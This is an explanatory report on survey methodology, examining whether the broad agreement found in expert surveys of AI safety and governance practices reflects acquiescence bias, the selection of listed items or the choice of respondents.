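# Why expert surveys of AI safety practices find so much agreement: acquiescence, selection and missing options

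## What the surveys ask and what they report

In an expert survey of AI safety practices, researchers list safeguards that AI companies could adopt and ask people who work on AI risk what they think of each one. The safeguards include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, hiring outside auditors, and registering very large training runs with a government. Few of these were established practice in spring 2023, when researchers sent out the survey this report starts from. Companies were already releasing powerful systems and governments were drafting rules, and expert opinion was one of the few kinds of evidence that anyone could collect quickly.

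Respondents to these surveys endorse nearly everything on the list. In 2023, 51 experts rated 50 practices, and the average rating for every practice was positive. The agreement may be real. People who study a hazard often converge on basic precautions, and an expert can reasonably think that a company should check a dangerous product before selling it. But researchers can also produce agreement unintentionally through how they word the statements, what they list and whom they ask. Either explanation could account for a near-unanimous score.

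### Items, scales and samples

An *item* is a statement or question that survey respondents rate. Nearly all items in the 2023 survey begin with "AGI labs should" and then name a practice. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and an AGI lab is a company trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

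Respondents rate each item on a *Likert scale*, a graded scale of agreement named after Rensis Likert, who described it in 1932. The usual version in this field has five steps: strongly disagree (-2), somewhat disagree (-1), neither agree nor disagree (0), somewhat agree (1) and strongly agree (2). "I don't know" is a separate answer with no number.

Researchers then summarise the ratings in two main ways. One is the share of respondents who agree, which lumps "somewhat" and "strongly" together. The other is the mean of the numbers. They can come apart. If ten people all somewhat agree, the share is 100% and the mean is 1.0. If seven strongly agree and three strongly disagree, the share drops to 70% while the mean only slips to 0.8, and a reader who sees the mean alone would miss a serious split. (A standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread, would reveal it.)

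How much agreement counts as consensus is a convention. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of 29 European AI experts, used cut-offs of 80% for high consensus, 70% for medium and 60% for low. Other researchers use different cut-offs, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over another.

A survey's results depend as much on who answers as on how they answer. The *sampling frame* is the list of people who receive an invitation. For an opinion poll, researchers would ideally draw names at random from the whole population, which would let them estimate roughly how far off the result may be. Nobody has a register of AI safety experts to draw from, so researchers in this field use a *purposive sample*, whose members they choose by judgement rather than at random. This is a reasonable way to reach the people who know most, but the researchers may misjudge whom to invite.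 That error is easy to overlook when the means come with 95% confidence intervals, as they do in the 2023 survey, because such intervals cover only the error that arises from drawing people by chance.

### The 2023 survey

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. All seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They chose sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society and a residual group), then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added individuals this process had missed. They judged expertise by publications and role, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named included people with standing in the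 field, such as Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Jason Matheny of RAND.

The questionnaire opened with definitions and then presented 50 statements about development, deployment, monitoring, risk management, outside scrutiny, information security and communication. Some were concrete, for instance that labs should have a chief risk officer, or that at least two people should make critical decisions about a model. Others left the substance open, for instance that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models. Respondents had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes.

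Respondents gave 2,285 ratings in total, or about 45 each, which left them less than 15 seconds per rating even ignoring the time spent on definitions and background questions. That is enough time for an expert to report a view she already holds on, say, outside audits, but probably not enough to work out a new view on an unfamiliar proposal.

The results were lopsided. Averaged over all 50 items, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed and 4.6% disagreed. The mean across items was 1.39, a little nearer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". For 28 of the 50 practices, more than half of the respondents chose "strongly agree". Seven practices reached 98% agreement:

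- risk assessment before deployment
- evaluations for dangerous capabilities
- third-party audits of models
- safety restrictions on use
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses
- monitoring of deployed systems and their uses
- internal review of research before publication

Respondents could not skip any of these seven, so 98% here means 50 people out of 51.

Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were on the "disagree" side, or about 103 ratings, an average of two per respondent. The statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%. That item was optional, and the published percentages fit a count of 37 answers, so the 16.2% seems to represent six people.

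No practice had a negative mean, but a positive mean does not require majority support. The lowest-ranked item, that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, had a mean of 0.4. The published percentages fit 38 answers: 16 people agreed, 5 disagreed, 11 neither agreed nor disagreed, and 6 did not know. Only about 42% of those who answered endorsed the practice, but its mean was positive because the calculation leaves out "don't know" answers and agreement outweighed disagreement among the rest. It was the only one of the 50 practices without majority support. Respondents were also unsure about a few others. A quarter (25.5%) did not know whether labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a company-wide system for identifying and handling risks, and the authors suspect that many had never encountered the term. Respondents were evidently willing to use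 the neutral and "don't know" options that the questionnaire offered.

Schuett and colleagues also compared sectors and found that respondents from AGI labs agreed most, with a mean of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. They describe the gaps between labs and the other two groups as statistically significant. For labs against academia, they report a Mann-Whitney statistic (a measure of how often members of one group outrank members of the other) of 325,295. With 25 people in one group and 13 in the other, the statistic could not exceed 325 if they had compared people, so they must have compared individual ratings. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so treating them as independent overstates the certainty of the result. Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between sectors on single items.

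Still, lab respondents, whose employers would have to carry out the practices, were generally not more reluctant than the others to support them. The clearest exception in the raw numbers is notifying a government before deployment, which lab respondents rated 0.5 on average and academics 1.5, though with groups this small that gap was not statistically significant either.

All these figures date from spring 2023 and should be cited with that date. The authors could find no sign then that any AGI lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, and no public information on emergency response plans. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had written safety frameworks with commitments to pause if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, and the EU had a law with specific duties for the largest models. An expert who took the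 same questionnaire in late 2026 would partly be rating company policy and legislation, whereas the 2023 respondents were rating proposals. It is hard to guess whether that would raise or lower the scores. Experts might support the practices more because they are familiar, or less because three years of watching them at work had been disappointing.

### Later surveys

Uuk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 measures for reducing risks from general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can put to many different uses. The specialists came from AI safety, critical infrastructure, the study of democratic processes and other fields. They judged how effective each measure would be in four areas of systemic risk, roughly the risks that threaten society at large. The main result resembles the one from 2023, in that experts considered a wide range of the measures both effective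 and technically feasible. But this is a different kind of support, because a person can believe that a measure would work and is feasible without believing that companies should adopt it.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three surveys. It deals with thresholds, the predefined points at which a company or regulator should take extra precautions with an AI system. Researchers at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and at institutes including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ran it jointly in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, 268 of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. The questionnaire had 98 statements under 13 questions, all optional, on the same scale from -2 to 2. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds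 (a mean of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They split over the role of thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. They also rejected some statements outright, which did not happen in 2023. Schuett, Choi and colleagues call their findings "a snapshot of views at a moment in time".

Expert surveys from 2026 mostly cover topics related to AI safety practices rather than the practices themselves. The closest to a survey of safety practices is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The researchers put more than 70 questions to 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Most respondents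 (87%) were serving or had served in the US government. The paper reports broad support for guardrails but low confidence that institutions can deliver them.

Some of the figures are similar to those of 2023. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 93% of the 42 respondents who completed the cybersecurity part favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI, and 96% of respondents agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But these are views on public policy and military use, and the questionnaire was not a list of practices for AI companies, so comparing its percentages with those of 2023 cannot show whether support has grown.

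Two other projects collected related expert judgments. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025 and asked who bears responsibility for each. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but the results don't show what the experts think these groups should do. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts graded eight companies' safety and security performance from A to F against standards set beforehand. Evidence of what experts think of particular company practices therefore still comes largely from the 2023 ratings.

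### What the results were for

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described a simple path by which safeguards become law: companies experiment, best practices emerge from the experiments, standards bodies draw on those practices, and legislators codify the standards. They said their survey was mainly meant to help best practices emerge, though they expected it could also inform standards and legislation.

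They suggested that AGI labs could compare their own conduct with the 50 practices and look for gaps. Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK could use the findings to decide which provisions to write into law, such as a duty to audit powerful systems before deployment. For standard-setters, they pointed to the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, and the European bodies that were drafting standards for the EU's AI Act.

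The public summary was less guarded than the paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *New Survey* announced "broad expert consensus" in its headline, and a headline is what a busy official is likely to remember. The thresholds survey reached policymakers more directly still. The programme in the 

OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists a presentation of the paper by Karine Perset, one of its authors, at an AI Action Summit session on 7 February 2025, months before publication.

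These uses require different strengths of evidence. A lab that wants a checklist needs only a sensible list, and it loses little if true support for a practice is 70% rather than 90%. A legislator who cites expert consensus to justify imposing a duty needs evidence that experts in general hold the view, that they meant it as a recommendation, and that they would still hold it after the duty's burdens were assessed.

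### The argument under test

Between "respondents agreed" and "experts agree that companies should do this" lies an argument, and it has at least four premises:

1. The ratings express judgements of what the statements say.
2. The list fairly represents what someone could propose.
3. To agree with a practice is to want it at its cost.
4. The respondents stand for the field.

Therefore, experts agree that AI companies should do these things.

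Schuett and colleagues do not make the argument in this form, and they qualify parts of it. They write that their list of practices was "by no means comprehensive", and that readers should take the ratings as views on the general idea of each practice, leaving open why, how and when to carry it out. But they also conclude that leading experts have reached a consensus in favour of a whole portfolio of practices, and the policy uses described above depend on that stronger claim.

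The first assumption is that a rating reflects the respondent's judgement of the statement's content. This would be false if people tended to agree with statements of any kind, or if each respondent read her preferred version into a vague statement. The authors suspect that their abstract wording did raise agreement, and they call this "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of a practice once it has broad support. Policy often does develop this way, but two experts who both strongly agree with "appropriate" restrictions may want quite different ones, and may find this out only when somebody drafts the rule.

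The finding that 50 of 51 respondents want third-party audits depends little, if at all, on what else was on the survey's list of practices, but the finding that experts endorse practically every safety practice depends entirely on how that list was chosen. If the researchers had collected only proposals that were already popular in the field, near-universal approval would reflect that selection and be little evidence of how demanding experts are.

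None of the survey's statements mentions cost. The statement that a lab's information security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies scored a mean of 1.4. A respondent could give it the top score as an aspiration, or as something worth a large part of a company's budget and months of delay. The statements don't specify timing either, and the paper acknowledges that some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period just before AGI.

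The 51 respondents, out of a carefully chosen 92, may represent the field reasonably well if "the field" means the fairly small group who worked on the safety and governance of AGI in 2023. The claim that they represent the field needs much more support if it includes everyone with relevant expertise, including engineers from aviation or nuclear power and AI researchers who doubt that AGI is a useful concept.

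*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods of addressing them are most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and "no clear majority". This is a forecast, and it concerns two countries with rival governments. The proposed survey would also require respondents to choose some methods over others, whereas the 2023 respondents could approve of all 50 practices. The same experts could approve of the same practices and still disagree about which are most promising.

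If one of the premises fails, these ratings are poor evidence that experts want the practices, though experts may still want them. A premise can also fail partly. A small tendency to agree with any statement could hardly explain 98% support for risk assessment before deployment, but it might well explain the positive mean rating of a practice that 42% of respondents endorsed.

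## Acquiescence: agreeing with whatever is asserted

The argument's first premise, that a rating expresses what the respondent thinks of the statement, fails for anyone who tends to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call this tendency *acquiescence bias*. Such a person would agree with either "I rarely feel sad" or "I often feel sad". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) uses this example and counts more than a hundred studies that document the tendency. If some of the 51 experts answered the 2023 survey this way, part of the 85.2% average agreement does not reflect their views on safeguards.

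People also agree with a statement because they think it is right, which is the obvious explanation for agreement with "labs should assess risks before deployment", or because agreeing makes them look good. Survey researchers call the second reason social desirability. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* distinguishes it from acquiescence, which does not depend on the content of the item. An AI researcher who is afraid of looking reckless will agree that labs should commission outside audits and reject the claim that labs can do without them, so reversing the statement would reveal acquiescence but not social desirability. Schuett and colleagues collected the ratings without recording names, which lowers the pressure to look good but may not remove it.

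Acquiescence may result from satisficing or deference. *Satisficing* means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A respondent who does this may agree with everything, but she may also tick "don't know" or the middle of the scale every time. *Deference* means going along with what the researcher seems to believe.

### Why people do it

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations for acquiescence, each with some evidence behind it. Some people are agreeable by temperament and avoid friction, even when answering a questionnaire. Others take the statement to be the researcher's own opinion and defer to it, especially if they feel the researcher outranks them. The third explanation is Jon Krosnick's theory of satisficing in surveys. People who test a claim tend to look for reasons it might be true, so a respondent who wants to save effort can stop at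 the first one and agree.

*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a related account, in which people automatically accept a sentence when they read it and need a second step to reject it. Respondents who lack the ability or motivation for that step go on accepting the sentence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser had considered much the same explanations (personality, status, not knowing what to answer) in their 1981 book on question wording. Their chapter on the subject is titled "The Acquiescence Quagmire", according to the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research.

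In a *split-ballot experiment*, researchers randomly give respondents different wordings of the same question. In one from 1974, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked half its sample whether they agreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". The other half had to choose whether men were better suited, women were better suited, or both were equally suited. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, report that 47.0% agreed with the statement but only 33.1% picked "men" when they had to choose. When the survey repeated the experiment in 1982, the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%.

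Acquiescence may not account for the whole gap of 13 or 14 points. The second version also offered an attractive answer, "equally suited", which respondents to the agree-disagree version had to think of for themselves.

The belief declined by almost the same amount on both versions, 9.3 points on one and 8.7 on the other. An analyst who consistently used either version would have described the trend correctly but been unsure of the level. Something similar could be true of the 50 AI practices. If acquiescence raises agreement with every statement by about the same amount, audits really are more popular than notifying rival labs, even if both scores are too high. Schuman and Scott caution that other wording effects may not be so constant.

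### Asking the question both ways

A cleaner test keeps the agree-disagree format but gives a random half of the sample a *positive-keyed* item, which asserts the claim, and the other half a *negative-keyed* item, which asserts its opposite. Schuman and Presser did this with the statement that individuals are more responsible than social conditions for crime, and the reverse statement that social conditions are more responsible. If nobody acquiesces, the share who agree with one version should match the share who disagree with the other, apart from sampling error.

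Hill and Roberts (2023) tested for acquiescence on 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They took many of the questions from published studies of rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts, and wrote a reversed version of every question. "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", for instance, became "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". They counted respondents as endorsing the original claim if they accepted the original wording or rejected the reversed one, and counted "don't know" as not endorsing. Endorsement was higher with the original wording for 52 of the 53 questions. The pattern held when they restricted the analysis to 35 questions whose reversal was logically unambiguous, and paying respondents for correct answers did not eliminate it. Cruz and colleagues, in *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, later reanalysed the data and reproduced the main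 result.

Some of the gaps were very large. When the item asserted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server on 28 October 2016, 64% endorsed the claim, compared with 22% when the item denied it.

Most of these items concern facts, which respondents may not know. A few concern norms and are closer to the AI surveys. In one pair, 80% agreed that presidential candidates "should accept the outcome of elections even if they narrowly lose", but only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not accept" the outcome. This 28-point gap on a popular "should" statement is a reason to worry about relying on the 2023 ratings.

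But the two statements are not exact opposites. A person can think that a losing candidate should concede and also that nothing obliges him to. Reversing "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits" raises the same problem. It could become "labs need not commission audits" or "labs should not commission audits", and someone indifferent to audits could accept the first and reject the second.

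A very high level of agreement does not by itself indicate acquiescence, and there may be none where nearly everyone holds a firm view. When Saris and colleagues interviewed voters in the Dutch town of Zaanstad in 1998, 90.7% agreed that it is important that many citizens vote, and 93.0% of those given the opposite assertion disagreed with it. The test therefore found no acquiescence on this statement, although the same voters did show signs of it on two less clear-cut items, about whether they would be ashamed to admit not having voted and whether they would admit it.

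### The midpoint correction

With both wordings in hand, researchers can estimate how many people really hold the view. Let *T* be the true share who endorse the claim and *b* the amount by which acquiescence shifts the result. The positive-keyed version yields too much endorsement, *P* = *T* + *b*, and the negative-keyed version too little, *N* = *T* − *b*. Adding the two equations removes *b*, and subtracting them removes *T*:

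*T* = (*P* + *N*) / 2  and  *b* = (*P* − *N*) / 2

True endorsement is the midpoint of the two results, and the original wording inflates it by half the gap between them. This correction gives 43% endorsement and 21 points of inflation for the item about the FBI director, and 66% and 14 points for the item about accepting election results.

All of this assumes that acquiescence affects answers equally in both directions. Hill and Roberts say they did not test this assumption, and they advise researchers to publish both results as well as the midpoint.

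Suppose that a share *a* of respondents would agree with anything, and that a fraction *s* of them hold the view in question. The positive-keyed version wrongly counts the ones who don't, so it is too high by *a*(1 − *s*). The negative-keyed version misses the ones who do, so it is too low by *as*. The gap between the versions is always *a*, but their midpoint is accurate only if *s* is one half. For a fringe conspiracy theory, *s* is probably small, and the truth lies nearer to the lower figure. For a popular safety practice, *s* is probably large, because most people who would have agreed out of habit also agree on reflection. The midpoint would then correct too much.

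The wording of a question also affects the answers. People are more likely to say "no" when asked whether a policy is bad than "yes" when asked whether it is good. This raises measured support for the policy on the negatively worded version and can hide acquiescence.

Misreading has the opposite effect. Saris and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people judging simple statements about numbers made errors on 35% of those containing "not" and 2% of the affirmative ones. In a 1918 experiment, people took 1.7 seconds to answer an affirmative question, 3.4 seconds for one with a single negative and 7.6 seconds for one with a double negative. Disagreeing with a negated statement is a kind of double negative.

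Misreading a reversed statement distorts results most where support is high. Suppose 95% of experts want audits, nobody acquiesces, and one reader in ten overlooks the "not" in the reversed statement. The original statement would show 95% support and the reversed one 86%. An analyst who applied the midpoint formula would report 90.5% support and 4.5 points of acquiescence that doesn't exist.

Researchers disagree about how serious such problems are in practice. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing items is probably almost never a good way to deal with response bias. *Accentuating the Negative* describes an experiment in a 2004 Canadian survey that randomly gave half the sample negatively worded statements about political influence and the other half positively worded ones. It found no evidence that the negative wording was a problem.

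Reversing a statement should change only the direction of the claim. The polling firm YouGov asked some Britons whether they agreed with quitting the European Convention on Human Rights to allow tighter border control, and 38% did. It asked others whether the UK should remain in the convention so that everyone could enjoy legal protection of their rights, and 21% disagreed. Averaging the two figures puts support for leaving at about 30%, but when YouGov asked a third group a neutral question, only 20% wanted to leave. The reasons included in the statements had also influenced people's answers, and averaging does not correct for that.

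### Do experts acquiesce?

The 2023 data cannot show how much of the agreement is acquiescence, because agreeing with any of the 50 statements means wanting more caution, scrutiny or openness from AI labs. An expert who sincerely wanted all 50 practices would have given the same answers as one who agreed with every statement regardless of its content. Two statements say that labs should not do something: they should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that it is safe enough, and they should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. But agreeing with these also means favouring a safeguard. The survey had no statement like "AGI labs can deploy powerful models without an outside audit", which a supporter of these practices would reject.

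The survey's pace was under 15 seconds per rating, so respondents may have taken shortcuts. Someone who reads four words a second needs nearly ten of those seconds to read the 38-word statement on internal audit teams, and less than three to read the ten-word statement on notifying other labs. If rejecting a statement requires a second mental step, people in a hurry would be more likely to skip it.

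The three explanations of acquiescence lead to different expectations for experts. Deference to the researcher probably mattered little, since many of the people invited were at least as prominent as the people asking. An agreeable temperament is presumably about as common among AI researchers as elsewhere. Satisficing should be rare for practices that respondents had already argued about at work and more common for unfamiliar ones.

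Enterprise risk management was apparently unfamiliar, and a quarter of respondents said they did not know rather than simply agreeing. Only 42% endorsed notifying other labs, so at most about 42% of respondents can have been agreeing with everything, unless the people who skipped that item were very different. This limit is weak because a person can acquiesce on the statements she finds difficult and think about the rest.

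Researchers have usually expected education to reduce acquiescence, and Schuman and Scott found some support for this. In 1982 the gap between the two versions of the question about women in politics was 22 points among people with less than 12 years of schooling, 14 or 15 points among those with exactly 12, and 4 points among those with more. In 1974 the pattern was less regular (23, 7 and 11 points), but the gap was again largest in the least educated group.

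Hill and Roberts at first also reported that less educated respondents acquiesced more. Cruz and colleagues then found a coding error in the data from one survey. The platform had recorded the education level of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above", and the analysis had treated this code as a point on an eight-step scale. Once Cruz and colleagues removed those 14 people, the relationship reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees seemed to acquiesce most. Hill and Roberts issued a correction.

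If acquiescence did rise with education, that would be a problem for surveys of experts, most of whom have advanced degrees. Cruz and colleagues suspected that some respondents had lied about their degrees and were also clicking through the questions. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original platform and 3,036 people on a panel with better quality control, where they could check each person's reported education against the company's records. On the original platform the average gap between wordings was about 12 points, compared with nearly 15 in the first study, and it again grew with education. On the better panel the gap was about 5 points and had no relationship with education. Attention checks did not fully remove the false pattern from the original platform's data.

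The better panel is the more useful comparison for the AI surveys, because Schuett and colleagues wrote to individuals they had picked, so nobody was posing as an expert to earn a fee. A gap of around 5 points is therefore the more plausible starting point, and there is no good reason to assume that a doctorate reduces it to zero. Knowing the subject apparently doesn't either. Cruz and colleagues also tested their respondents' political knowledge and found that the scores were unrelated to acquiescence, although the test had only four questions, about who holds which office, and required far less expertise than a career in AI safety. A "don't know" option may not help much either, since on the better panel the effect of wording was strongest when respondents could choose "not sure".

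The older American results point to an effect of education but the newer ones don't, and the reason is unclear. The older experiment compared two formats, while the newer ones reversed the claim, so they may measure partly different things.

### How much of the 85.2% could be acquiescence?

Half of the 5-point gap is 2.5 points, and half of the nearly 15-point gap in the original study is about 7. If acquiescence inflated the 2023 ratings by that much, correcting for it would lower the average agreement from 85.2% to between 78.2% and 82.7%.

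These figures use the midpoint, which assumes that half of the acquiescers really support the average practice. The small model above shows how much the corrected average depends on this assumption. The table gives that average for gaps of 5 and 14 points, under three assumptions about what acquiescers really think.

| Gap between wordings | No acquiescers support the practice | Half of them do | They support it as often as everyone else |
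|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80.2% | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| 14 points | 71.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |

The right-hand column seems more realistic than the left for proposals like red teaming or incident response plans, so the inflation would be less than 3 points. Average support stays above 70% even in the most pessimistic cell.

Acquiescence could change the result for a single practice more easily than it could change the average. If support for every practice fell by 2.5 points, all 49 practices with majority support would keep it. If support fell by 7 points, enterprise risk management, avoiding jumps in capabilities, and notifying affected parties would drop just below half. The mean for notifying other labs would stay positive under an average amount of acquiescence, but not under an effect as large as the one on the FBI item. To bring that mean down to zero, 7 of the 16 people who agreed,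 or 18% of everyone who answered the item, would have to move from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree".

These numbers may not apply to the AI experts. They come mostly from members of the public judging whether half-remembered news stories were true, usually with a choice of "true", "false" or "not sure", whereas the experts gave opinions about their own field on a five-point scale. Knowing the field should reduce acquiescence, but answering short, general statements at 15 seconds each could increase it. The gaps also vary so much between items, from zero on the importance of voting to 42 points on the FBI director, that an average from other surveys is a poor guide to any particular practice. A reversed-wording test among AI experts would be better evidence, though it would need far more than 51 respondents to detect a gap of 5 points.

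### Would a different scale be better?

Many methodologists would drop agree-disagree scales altogether. The usual replacement is an item-specific (or construct-specific) question, whose answer options describe what is being measured. For example, a survey can ask "How important is it that many citizens vote?" and offer answers from "very important" to "very unimportant".

Saris and colleagues point out that this also removes an ambiguity in "disagree". A man may disagree with "I like my wife" because he loves her. Some statements in the 2023 survey have the same ambiguity. One says labs should only gradually increase the computing power used for their largest training runs. Someone who sees no need for limits would disagree, and so might someone who wants the increases to stop.

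In Zaanstad, the item-specific versions of two of the three questions were much more reliable than the agree-disagree versions. Reliability here means the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. For the question about the importance of voting, it was 0.88 for the item-specific version and 0.46 and 0.36 for the two agree-disagree versions. The results were similar for the question about shame, but all versions of the third question had very low reliability. Saris, Revilla and colleagues also conclude in the published version of this research that agree-disagree scales produce answers of much lower quality.

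Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, found no advantage for item-specific questions over agree-disagree questions. They compared the two formats in the 2012 American National Election Study, using questions about whether people feel they have political influence. The agree-disagree questions were as reliable and valid as the item-specific ones, and equally valid even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. The wider literature leans towards item-specific questions but is not decisive. A 2022 review in *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy* counted five studies in which item-specific questions were more reliable, two in which agree-disagree questions were, and two with no difference. On validity, three studies favoured item-specific questions, none favoured agree-disagree questions, and six found no consistent difference.

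Most of this dispute is about whether a question ranks people correctly, so that those who score higher do feel more influential or care more about voting. A bias that raised everybody's score by the same amount would leave that ranking intact, but it would still distort the percentages that the AI surveys report as their headline results. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* draws the same distinction, saying that agree-disagree scales can inflate endorsement but that their effect on a measure's relationship with other variables is less clear. The null result of Lelkes and Weiss therefore does little to show that a figure such as 85.2% is not inflated.

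YouGov has tested the effect on the level of support for a policy opinion. It asked some respondents whether they agreed that the British government was not doing enough to help the people of Ukraine. When the question mentioned only agreeing, 22% agreed, and when it said "agree or disagree", 24% did. It asked others whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, and 17% said "too little". YouGov attributes the difference of 5 to 7 points to acquiescence, but some of it could equally come from the appeal of "about the right amount", which the first respondents were not offered. An item-specific version of the 2023 survey would probably have found somewhat lower support too, by an amount that depended on which alternatives it offered.

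## Who writes the statements

Even if respondents weigh every statement carefully rather than acquiesce, agreement can be high because of what the researchers chose to ask. The *item pool* is every proposal that could have been listed, whether or not it was. The argument's second premise is that the list fairly represents this pool. That premise is false if researchers, for good reasons or bad, list mostly proposals that their respondents already favour.

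### Where the 50 statements came from

Schuett and colleagues drew their statements from current practices at individual labs, practices that labs planned to adopt, proposals in the literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues. Their examples of current practices are risk assessments before deployment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Third-party model audits counted as a planned practice because OpenAI had announced that it would commission them. Incident reporting and audits of a lab's governance came from the literature. They do not give a source for each of the 50 statements or list the proposals they considered and left out, so an outsider cannot reconstruct the pool of candidate statements.

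All four sources probably favour proposals that already have supporters. A lab is unlikely to adopt or announce a practice unless someone senior there thinks it worthwhile. Scholars can publish ideas that nobody else likes, so the literature should be more varied, but the survey's researchers still decide which ideas to take from it. Discussions with colleagues may be the narrowest source, because in a small field consulting them comes close to asking the survey's respondents to propose the practices they will later rate.

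The field is so small that the same circle of people proposed governance audits, wrote the survey statement about them and rated it. Schuett and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on auditing language models as a source for the proposal. The paper's four authors include Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, and Hannah Rose Kirk, one of the named respondents. One respondent out of the 37 who answered that item cannot have changed the result much, and overlaps like this are hard to avoid.

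Practices that labs had already adopted scored higher. Schuett and colleagues describe risk assessment before deployment, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, red teaming and monitoring as established or under way at more than one lab. Their mean scores were all between 1.75 and 1.90. The means for a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, which no lab seemed to have, were between 1.29 and 1.39. We would expect this gap if drawing on company practice raises scores. But labs may also have started with the most obviously sensible precautions, in which case the experts were right to prefer them.

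The authors included some less popular proposals, such as notifying other labs before a model's release (endorsed by 42%) and letting rival labs' researchers examine the model first (59%). But readers cannot know how many such proposals the authors left out. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two evaluators to review the paper, and one recommended an explicit criterion for including and excluding statements. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and that the one who recommended the criterion had a minor conflict of interest.

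### How selection raises the average

A simple model shows how much selection can matter. Suppose that expert support for all the proposals in the pool follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 means that experts are evenly balanced for and against. Half the proposals then have more opponents than supporters. Now suppose that the researchers list only proposals with support above 0.5. The average support on the list is

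*φ*(0.5) / (1 − *Φ*(0.5)) = 0.352 / 0.309 = 1.14

where *φ*(0.5) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off and 1 − *Φ*(0.5) is the share of the pool above it. The average goes from 0 to 1.14 without anyone changing their mind or answering carelessly. Selection also makes the proposals look more alike, because the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.52.

This example illustrates the effect but does not estimate its size in any real survey. Nobody knows how support is distributed across the pool of proposals or applied a numerical cut-off to it. The 1.14 is measured in standard deviations of support across proposals, so it is not comparable with the survey's mean of 1.39, which is on a scale from -2 to 2.

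The model also helps show what we can infer about the pool from a high average on the list. The table varies the pool's popularity and keeps the cut-off at 0.5 and the standard deviation at 1.

| Average support in the pool | Share of the pool above the cut-off | Average support on the list |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 16% | 1.03 |
| 0 | 31% | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.30 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.51 |

The highest and lowest pools differ by 1.5 points, but the lists differ by only about half a point. Experts who dislike most proposals and experts who like most of them would therefore give fairly similar ratings to a list compiled this way. A high average is weak evidence of how demanding experts are in general, but it is still good evidence that they support the practices on the list.

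In practice, researchers have to guess which proposals experts support. Suppose the pool's mean is 0 again, and the researchers' guesses have a correlation of 0.7 with actual support. If they list every proposal they guess to be above 0.5, the list averages only 0.80, and about 16% of the proposals on it have more opponents than supporters. That would be eight proposals on a list of 50, but no proposal in the 2023 survey had a negative mean. The researchers may have known their colleagues' opinions very well or included only proposals they were sure of. Acquiescence could have lifted a few scores above zero. Or the pool may have been popular to begin with, in which case much of the consensus is real.

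### The 2024 list

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, explain in more detail how they chose their measures. They reviewed academic papers, industry reports and policy documents, and selected measures using their own judgement and eight guiding criteria. The criteria included whether experts had recommended the measure for similar risks, whether it could plausibly reduce systemic risk, whether it had worked in related contexts, and whether some companies already used it.

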